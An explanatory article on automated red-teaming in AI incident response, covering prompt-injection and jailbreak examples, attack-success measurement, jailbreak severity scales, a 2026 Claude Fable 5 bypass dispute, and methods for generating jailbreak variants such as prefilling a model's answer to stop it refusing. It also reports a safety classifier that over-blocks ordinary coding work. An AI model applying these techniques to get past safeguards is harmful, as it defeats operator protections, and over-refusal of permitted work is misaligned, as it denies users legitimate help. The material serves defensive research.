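# Automated red-teaming in AI incident response: generating variants of a known vulnerability, fixing it and testing the fix

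## Vulnerabilities, red-teaming and incident response in AI systems

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find failures before others do. In automated red-teaming, software writes the attacks, runs them and scores the results. This software is usually a language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies mostly red-team a product before they release it. The same tools are also useful after release, when someone reports a way to make a live AI system misbehave and the operator has to find out how far the problem extends, fix it and test the fix. This work is called incident response, and it runs from the first report of a vulnerability or attack to a verified fix and the lessons learned.

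### What counts as a vulnerability

In ordinary software, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the designers meant to prevent. AI systems have such flaws too, but their distinctive vulnerabilities lie in behaviour that a model has learned. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written by members of Microsoft's internal AI red team, separates the weakness that makes an attack possible from the attack's impact. Its example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant puts a malicious link in its summary. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish the operator's instructions from the text they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or leak the user's data. An operator uses the impact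 to judge how urgently to repair the weakness.

Someone also has to decide how the system should have behaved. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2024), the organisers of a public red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacker conference had no existing standard definition of a flaw. They chose to count any behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document in which a developer describes how a model and its safeguards should behave.

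A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should have blocked. Suppose a school gives its pupils a maths tutor built on a language model and sets it up to offer hints but never final answers. A pupil asks for an answer and gets a hint, then asks for a short play in which a teacher reads out the answer key. The tutor writes the play, including the answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock a wide range. The pupil's request would be a universal jailbreak only if the same trick also worked for most of the other things the tutor withholds.

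The attacker in a prompt injection doesn't have to be the user. They can put instructions in material that the AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applicants' CVs. Without touching the recruiter's system, one applicant adds invisible text to their CV that instructs the model to approve it for interview.

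### How these weaknesses differ from software bugs

The comparison with SQL injection in David C's title is useful because programmers know how to prevent SQL injection. In that attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. A parameterised query prevents this by making the database treat whatever arrives through the form as data. A language model has no equivalent boundary, because it receives the operator's instructions and outside material, such as a job applicant's CV, as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to the operator's instructions, or mark off the outside material, and both make a successful attack less likely. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, and that operators should aim to reduce its likelihood and impact.

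There is also no faulty line of code to find, because an AI model learns from data rather than following a programmer's logic. CSET notes that this often makes its vulnerabilities harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a red team with a prompt that draws out a harmful reply may still not know how often the prompt works, why it works or which other prompts would do the same. People may also disagree about how harmful the reply is. A conventional security flaw, by contrast, is usually reproducible and explainable, and its severity is straightforward to assess.

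The uncertainty about frequency comes from the way these systems run. Most models choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one occasion and compliance on the next. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect by sending 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak applied, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. In their baseline test not one request succeeded. When they asked for 100 answers to each request at an ordinary randomness setting, a judge model (a model that decides whether an attempted attack succeeded) found a harmful answer to half of them. The model is old and nobody had checked that judge against human ratings, so the 50% is a rough figure. The arithmetic behind it is general. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries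 is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K,$$

which for a 1% attack rises to about 60% after 90 tries. One refusal therefore says little about whether a reported attack is real, and just as little about whether a fix has worked.

An operator who learns of an attack can add a filter for its telltale phrase, but unlike a patch that removes the cause of a software bug, the filter may block only the reported example. David C warns against relying on lists of such phrases because attackers have endless ways to rephrase.

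Some flaws in AI products are still ordinary bugs. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a video-processing service that ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media component. A specially made file could exploit it to reach the company's internal resources. The service's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. The flaw did not involve the model's behaviour, so there was no need to generate many reworded variants of the attack.

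### The layers an operator can repair

A deployed AI system consists of a model and the components around it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, includes the model, prompts, outputs, retrieval sources (the documents a system looks up) and tool permissions among the things an incident team has to handle. A mitigation (any change that blocks an attack or limits its harm) can go into several of these places.

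The deepest layer to fix is the model, which its provider can retrain or, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests, roll back to an earlier version known to be safe. The system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, is the next layer up, and the operator can rewrite it without any training. Safety classifiers are separate models that read inputs or outputs and block those they score as dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" catches more attacks but also refuses more legitimate users.

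Tool permissions determine what a successful attack can achieve. David C relays a rule for setting them: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have only tools that a stranger may use, and the protection would hold however an attacker worded the email. The last defence is control over access to the system, since a provider can revoke an attacker's account or take the affected service offline. Anthropic combines several such defences because each is imperfect, an approach security engineers call defence in depth.

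### Manual, automated and mixed red-teaming

The term "red-teaming" goes back to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which planners tried to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues distinguish three methods of red-teaming AI systems in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024). In manual red-teaming, people write the prompts and assess the replies. In automated red-teaming, AI models or templates generate the inputs, and classifiers sometimes grade the outputs. Mixed red-teaming typically starts with prompts written by people and uses software to generate more from them.

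OpenAI used the mixed method to test DALL-E 3, an image generator. Human testers found gaps in areas such as misleading images and sexually explicit content, and GPT-4 generated a larger set of prompts using theirs as seeds. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused or adequately rewrote each prompt that broke the rules. An operator with a reported jailbreak is in much the same position, except that the seed attack comes from outside, often with little explanation.

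OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says that automated methods offer scale but tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that did not work. CSET points out that an automation framework also cannot decide what failures to look for. At the DEF CON contest, entrants had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to cause bad outputs. Software made the repeated trials much less tedious, but a team of judges still spent the whole weekend evaluating the reports by hand.

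### Early history, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 most red-teaming of language models was manual. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with a public collection of 38,961 attacks written by people. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated method in which an attacking model generates test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. Half a million questions to a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%.

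The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and the rate rose above 40%. But 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept generating variations of one successful question about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Perez and colleagues offered their method as a complement to manual testing.

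Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, a general tool for automated red-teaming, as open-source software in February 2024. It began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts. A security professional supplies a goal and some starting prompts. PyRIT sends a prompt to the target, scores the reply and uses the score to compose the next prompt. It also records the exchange for later analysis.

OpenAI published two papers in November 2024: the account of human testing by Ahmad and colleagues, and a technical study aimed at the repetition that Perez and colleagues had run into. The technical study, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), splits the task in two. A language model first lists many varied goals, each with its own test of success. The researchers then train an attacker model to reach those goals and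 reward it for attacks that both work and differ from its earlier ones. The separate tests let them cover prompt injection, where an attacker might want almost anything, and a goal could be as harmless as making the model mention that someone has won a car.

### The stages of a response

A response to a reported vulnerability runs through eight stages.

1. Report: a user, an outside researcher or the operator's own staff describe the attack.
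2. Reproduction: the operator runs the attack, enough times to learn how often it works.
3. Severity rating: the operator judges what an attacker would gain from it, and how easily.
4. Variant generation: people or tools produce variants of the seed attack, which use the same weakness with different wording, target, format or steps. Proliferation is the automatic generation of many variants from one or a few seeds.
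5. Mitigation: the operator changes one or more layers of the system.
6. Validation: testers try a held-out set, meaning attacks they kept out of the making of the fix, and adaptive attacks, which they develop against the repaired system with feedback from it. They also check that harmless requests still get through.
7. Release: the fix goes live for all users.
8. Review: the operator records what went wrong and keeps the attacks as tests for later versions.

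*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) summarises the four phases of incident response that the US standards institute NIST sets out for conventional computer security: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. None of these phases is dedicated to generating variants of a known vulnerability. A programmer who finds a bug can read the surrounding code to see what else it affects, but the operator of a model mostly has to find out by trying different inputs.

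The stages of incident response can overlap. Anthropic, which in June 2026 responded to a reported bypass of its model Claude Fable 5, plans to begin preliminary mitigations against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. If a fix fails validation, responders return to mitigation.

Many incident responses never start because the vendor isn't told about the vulnerability. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors offered no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

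### Measuring attacks and fixes

Two measurements recur at almost every stage. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. Suppose an operator picks 20 things the system should refuse to do, attacks each of them 10 times, and also sends 1,000 harmless requests, once before a fix and once after it. The results of this invented case might be:

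| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, of 200 | 30 (15%) | 4 (2%) |
| Goals reached at least once, of 20 | 8 (40%) | 3 (15%) |
| Harmless requests blocked, of 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 30 (3%) |

The remaining success rate is 2% when measured per attempt but 15% when measured per goal, from the same data. The fix has also tripled the number of harmless requests the system refuses, which means 20,000 more refusals on a service that receives a million such requests a day.

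The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues used several methods to score attacks that translate a request into a less common language. A keyword check, which counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model that looked for a specific and convincing answer gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

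Attack success rates are estimates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two rates can be compared only if they measure quantities that it makes sense to compare, and measure them accurately. Testers comparing rates before and after a fix therefore need to keep the goals, the number of tries and the judge the same, and to know how often the judge is wrong.

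### Three separate questions about automation

Claims for automated red-teaming often conflate three questions that need different evidence. One is whether the tools can find new weaknesses. In a fair test of this, the tools start without a vulnerability report and the testers count previously unknown failures, as Perez and colleagues did with their half-million questions.

Another question is whether automated tools can map a known weakness. The tool starts from a seed attack and should be judged by how much of the family of related attacks it covers. A tool can have a high success rate and still cover little of that family, as the attacker that kept returning to invisibility did.

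How much automation shortens a response, measured from the report to a verified fix, depends on which step is slow. A tool that writes thousands of variants in an afternoon saves days if writing variants was the slow step, but much less if the operator is waiting for experts to judge the replies or for a retrained model. Microsoft's announcement of PyRIT reported a large time saving, but in a planned exercise rather than an incident.

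## Reproducing a report and rating its severity

After receiving a report, the operator must first reproduce the attack, but some reports contain little information to help. Google collects jailbreak reports through feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that users can mark an answer as unsafe but have nowhere to describe the method that produced it. Google says it does not run a disclosure programme because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, asks for reports by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it screenshots of several dangerous answers obtained with a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

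### Making the attack work again

To rerun an attack, engineers need the exact version of the model and its safeguards, the randomness setting, the whole conversation and a list of the tools the model could use. They need the whole conversation because some attacks build up gradually. Kumari's *Explained* describes Crescendo, a technique Microsoft identified that moves from harmless questions to restricted content in fewer than ten exchanges. An engineer who pasted in only the last message would probably get a refusal.

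Safeguards can also change while the model keeps its name. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may behave differently over time, so a report that can't be reproduced may describe a gap that has since closed. When a classifier blocks a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes this happening during a search for research on jailbreaks. A tester who doesn't log which model replied could count an Opus answer as a successful attack on Fable 5.

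The next thing to establish is how often the attack works. Suppose someone reports that a coding assistant will write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) when the request comes in a certain disguise, and the attack succeeds in 12 of the operator's 20 reruns. The estimated success rate, $\hat p$, is 60%. With *n* independent runs, the usual margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

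which here is 21 percentage points either way. With 200 runs and the same success rate it shrinks to 7 points. The formula is useless when every run fails, but a rule of thumb covers that case: after *n* failures in a row, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Twenty refusals therefore leave room for an attack that works 15% of the time, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%.

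The operator also has to check whether it already knows about the attack. Two reports with different wording may describe variants of one attack, so comparing their text isn't enough. A list of known techniques helps, such as the one compiled by the nonprofit FAR.AI, which has more than 60 publicly documented entries according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). A report that matches an entry stays open, because the technique still works on this model. A match also means that attackers can look the technique up.

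Duplicates are harder to spot across companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for biological, chemical and nuclear risks let a researcher tell a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows this.

### Two comparisons with other models

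Testers can run two comparisons with other models to help rate a jailbreak's severity. In a baseline comparison, they give weaker, widely available models the same task without any jailbreak. If those models do it as well as the jailbroken model, the jailbreak gives an attacker little advantage, and the severity falls. In a transfer test, they try the jailbreak on other companies' models. If it works there too, the severity rises, because several companies have a vulnerability to fix.

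A scoring formula from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* builds in the transfer test. 0DIN, a bug-bounty platform for AI models, rates a jailbreak out of 10 from four measurements: the share of vendors affected (*V*), the share of models affected (*M*), the share of subject areas to which an attacker can redirect the technique (*R*), and the average quality of the forbidden output (*F*):

$$10 \times (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F).$$

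0DIN gives an example score of 6.95 to a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces output of 80% quality. The formula does not include a baseline comparison, so a jailbreak could score highly for drawing out information that any model would give without a jailbreak. Such a comparison was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026.

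### The Fable 5 incident

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. The public version, Fable 5, had classifiers meant to block those abilities, so anyone who thoroughly jailbroke it would have had something close to Mythos 5.

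Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the classifiers. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who described the test in a post for her company, Luta Security. The researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code instead, and turned the output into scripts for testing the fixes through several manual steps. Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

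Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, Fortune (2026) reported. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Jassy added that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies, were a concern. Anthropic told officials that the technique was relatively simple, that other models could do the same and that the finding did not show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

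The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The directive used export-control powers that the government had never before used to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

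Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and ran the baseline comparison. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover variants of the technique. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, which Anthropic doesn't claim in its own account.

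On June 26 the government agreed to let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

The new classifier wrongly flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't publish a false positive rate. Under its guidelines, secure coding, debugging and repairing known vulnerabilities are benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block. But the Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards with a request of that kind, and a classifier that blocks such requests will tend to block similar ones from ordinary programmers too.

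Moussouris had written in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against the first claim, but the extra refusals support the second. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that its public models still blocked most cyber work and that the company was working to reduce false positives in secure coding. Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks can apply for access with fewer blocks.

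### How serious was it?

The administration considered the jailbreak serious enough to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said that the government had warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Officials worried that Mythos-level abilities would reach people who shouldn't have them. In public, they supported this by citing the credibility of whoever reported the jailbreak. That credibility is a reason to investigate quickly, but it is little evidence of what an attacker would gain.

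Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the directive, called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak and said the government had given only verbal evidence of it. It said the flaws found in the demonstration Anthropic had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over a similar finding, new releases would essentially stop.

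Most of the outside experts on record took Anthropic's side. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the model had done what it was built to do. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts had called on the government to rescind the measure. The commentator Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, agreed that there had been no jailbreak but still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked. He argued that the government needs to be able to demand this in an emergency and deserves some deference when it says there is one. On that view, an operator may have to act before anyone has settled how severe a report is.

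The baseline comparison is the best evidence in the dispute, and it favours Anthropic, but Anthropic ran it on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The comparison also covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which were either already public or planted for the test. To learn how far the technique could go, a tester would have to try it on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

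The safeguards did fail in one case, the exploit demonstration, because Anthropic's guidelines list exploit development among the things Fable 5 should refuse. However, a much smaller model could produce the same result. Both sides therefore had a point, since the classifiers had a gap, but what got through it was, as far as anyone has shown, of little use to an attacker.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

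Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

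- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
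- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score. One that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. Otherwise, the total score across the axes sets the minimum severity level. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is possible soon, but they can't lower it.

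Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then, when no other tool could, would have received a serious rating, but a model that finds it today rates CJS-0 because every scanner detects it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two more examples from the draft. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and an attack found in common programming tutorials rates CJS-0.

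The draft makes one test decisive, and Anthropic relied on that same test in June. If the company's comparison was right, the Amazon finding would rate CJS-0. The rule makes sense on its own terms, but this result is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic run the comparison.

### The CNAS axes, and one report scored both ways

While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed its own four axes for rating jailbreaks. Universality is whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, many prompts in one domain or many prompts across several domains. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, over a longer conversation or throughout a long task that the model carries out alone. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, and capabilities that are already available rate lowest. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. CNAS doesn't assign points to the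 axes or give a formula for combining them.

Take the invented report about the coding assistant again, and suppose the team has finished its tests. The two schemes would treat the findings like this:

| What the tests found | Anthropic's draft scale | CNAS's axes |
|---|---|---|
| Two weaker public models write the same exploits without a jailbreak | Capability gain 0, so scoring stops at CJS-0 | Unlocks: low |
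| The disguise works for many kinds of exploit, but for nothing outside cybersecurity | Breadth: high, but no longer counts | Universality: middle |
| A novice usually succeeds on the first or second try | Ease of weaponization: high, but no longer counts | No separate axis |
| The model keeps complying through a long autonomous task | No separate axis | Depth: highest |
| A public post explains the technique without giving the prompt | Discoverability: high, but no longer counts | Diffusion: near the top |

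Anthropic's scale gives a single, definite rating, CJS-0. The CNAS axes give a mixed profile, and an official could cite depth and diffusion as grounds for a quick fix. If the two weaker models had failed to write the exploits, only one of the CNAS ratings would change. On Anthropic's scale, the other three scores would then count, and the rating could rise by several levels. An error in the baseline comparison therefore distorts the result far more on Anthropic's scale.

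The schemes also differ in scope, because Anthropic's scale covers only offensive cyber tasks. If the same disguise produced instructions for a biological weapon, it would reach the top of the CNAS universality axis, but its score on Anthropic's scale would stay the same.

### Who should do the rating

Under CNAS's proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would run a standing process for jailbreak incidents. They would take in reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, rate the incident's severity, share the findings within government and authorise public disclosure. The response would depend on the rating. The mildest is for the developer to patch the jailbreak, while stronger ones include restricting the model to users with a verified identity or cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen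 their security.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would instead give much of this work to an independent clearinghouse modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated fixes for software vulnerabilities between researchers and vendors since 1988. They object that developers grade reports about their own products, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to mark them down. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release, and says that even these clients dispute how severe its findings are. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each fix took, which developers now mostly keep to themselves.

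Resilient Cyber, written by a security practitioner, raises a different problem. Anthropic borrowed the idea of a common score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, even though the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The government has since switched to a method that considers such factors.

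The draft jailbreak scale has the same gap. A jailbreak would get the same score whether it worked on a customer-service chatbot or on an agent that controls a company's servers, though it could do far more harm through the agent. The model's developer can rate the technique, but a business that has built a product on the model has to work out for itself what the technique could do in that product.

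### What became of the draft

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a successor to the draft, version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's scale but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. The framework scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four axes: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two measure severity, the other two measure likelihood, and the combined rating runs from low to critical.

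Capability gain again matters most, and in the new framework it sets both a maximum and a minimum for the final rating. A score of 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. A score of 0 means that it offers nothing beyond existing tools. For example, a model might help to knock a website offline with a flood of traffic, but criminals already sell that service. The Forum adds that a jailbreak with a score of 0 isn't necessarily harmless, and that companies should handle it under their ordinary policies. Anthropic similarly fixed the Amazon bypass while insisting that it was minor.

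The Forum is taking comments on the framework until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework covers only cyber jailbreaks.

### What tools can do and what experts have to judge

Software can do most of the measuring. It can rerun a reported attack 200 times overnight, send the same task to ten other models and log which version answered. It can also test how broadly an attack works. FAR.AI did this in July 2026, running 1,500 attacks, assembled from its list of known techniques, against each of four leading models. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. It found 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, 249 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator could apply the same threshold to a single reported jailbreak to find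 out whether it is narrow or universal.

A result of zero from such a test applies only to the techniques tested. Less than a week after FAR.AI published its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Rating how much the output would help an attacker is harder to automate. A judge model can check that ten models all produced an exploit, but somebody has to know whether an exploit of that kind saves a skilled attacker a month or five minutes. On Anthropic's scale, the capability gain is lower if a jailbroken model produces many candidate exploits and only a few work, because the attacker needs an expert to pick them out. Raters need the same expertise to notice that few of the exploits work.

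They also have to separate what the model contributed from what the researchers did. Moussouris had read the report and knew what such work involves, so she could say that the Amazon team had built its test scripts through a manual, multi-step process, which a count of successful outputs would not have shown.

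## Generating variants of a known attack

A report usually describes one attack on one forbidden task. An operator who builds a fix from that example alone may block little beyond its exact wording, and testing the fix on the same example would not reveal the problem. Other versions of the attack can also succeed far more often than the reported one. In a test described in *Open, Closed and Broken*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used software to reword four questions about making explosive weapons, 100 times each. One closed-source model gave ingredients in reply to 5 of the rewordings about a bomb and 90 of those about a torpedo, so an operator who had received only a bomb version would have thought the weakness was rare.

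Operators need variants both to make a fix and to test it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) calls generating them "jailbreak proliferation" and contrasts it with the search for novel attacks. With the maths tutor that gave away answers in a play, a proliferation tool would try a film script or a bedtime story instead, and would use each to ask for other things the tutor withholds, such as next week's test. A discovery tool would also try approaches that don't involve fiction, such as posing as the head teacher. If a proliferation tool happens to find one of those, the operator should log it as a new report, because it reveals little about how widely the fiction trick works.

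Several of the methods below were first built to discover new attacks. An operator who uses them in an incident has to add a constraint that keeps the variants close to the seed attack.

### Summarising the seed and rewriting it

The simplest method needs only a seed attack, a list of forbidden goals and a language model. Peng and colleagues used the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For each new goal, they showed it the seed attack and asked it to summarise the attack's strategy, then write an attack in the same style for the new goal. A model with safety training may refuse such a request, so they also supplied the opening words of its answer, which makes it more likely to comply. They stopped after 1,000 attempts per strategy, divided evenly among the goals.

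Generating the variants takes about 1,000 calls to a mid-sized model, with no training and no access to the target, so a response team can start as soon as it has reproduced the attack. The number of variants mattered more than the model used to generate them. Going from no variants to 1,000 cut the success rate of attacks on the researchers' best defence from 12% to about 1.3%, while more capable models brought smaller and less consistent gains. The researchers padded the smaller sets with repeats so that every training set was the same size, which means the improvement came from the variety of examples rather than the amount of text.

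The method typically fails by changing the attack's goal and nothing else. Peng and colleagues also tested defences on attacks that changed the technique. For attacks that encode a request, the seeds used a Caesar cipher or ASCII numbers, and the unseen variants used Morse code. A model told to imitate a Caesar-cipher example is unlikely to produce Morse code, so the operator has to ask for other encodings explicitly. The loop also gets no feedback from the target, so an unknown number of the variants it produces don't work.

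### Recombining catalogued tactics

A second approach assembles attacks from parts that people have already collected. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, drew on a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. One request combined with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possibilities. An earlier system, WildTeaming, picked combinations at random. Zymet and colleagues, who work at the bank Capital One, added a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses repeatedly among many options and learns from each result. Each trial goes like this:

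1. The software draws 500 random combinations of a request and one or more tactics.
2. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
3. A very small neural network, with about 2,200 adjustable numbers in the one-tactic version, estimates how likely each combination is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is.
4. The software gives each combination a partly random score based on the two estimates, and passes the highest scorer to an attacker model, which writes the attack.
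5. The target replies, a judge model marks the attempt as a success or a failure, and the network updates its estimates.
6. If the attempt succeeded, the software bars that exact combination from later trials.

The score for combination *k* is a random draw from a bell curve,

$$\hat r_k \sim \mathcal N(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the predicted success and $\sigma_k$ the uncertainty. Suppose one combination has a prediction of 0.40 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.20. The second has the lower prediction but would still win about three draws in ten. Those wins are how the bandit explores parts of the catalogue it knows little about.

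A single setting controls how wide the curves are. Zymet and colleagues compared a "subtle" bandit, which explores more, with an "aggressive" one, which concentrates on what has worked. Each run stopped after 10,000 trials. Against Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, the results were:

| | Random combination | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
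| Different requests among the successes | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity between successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

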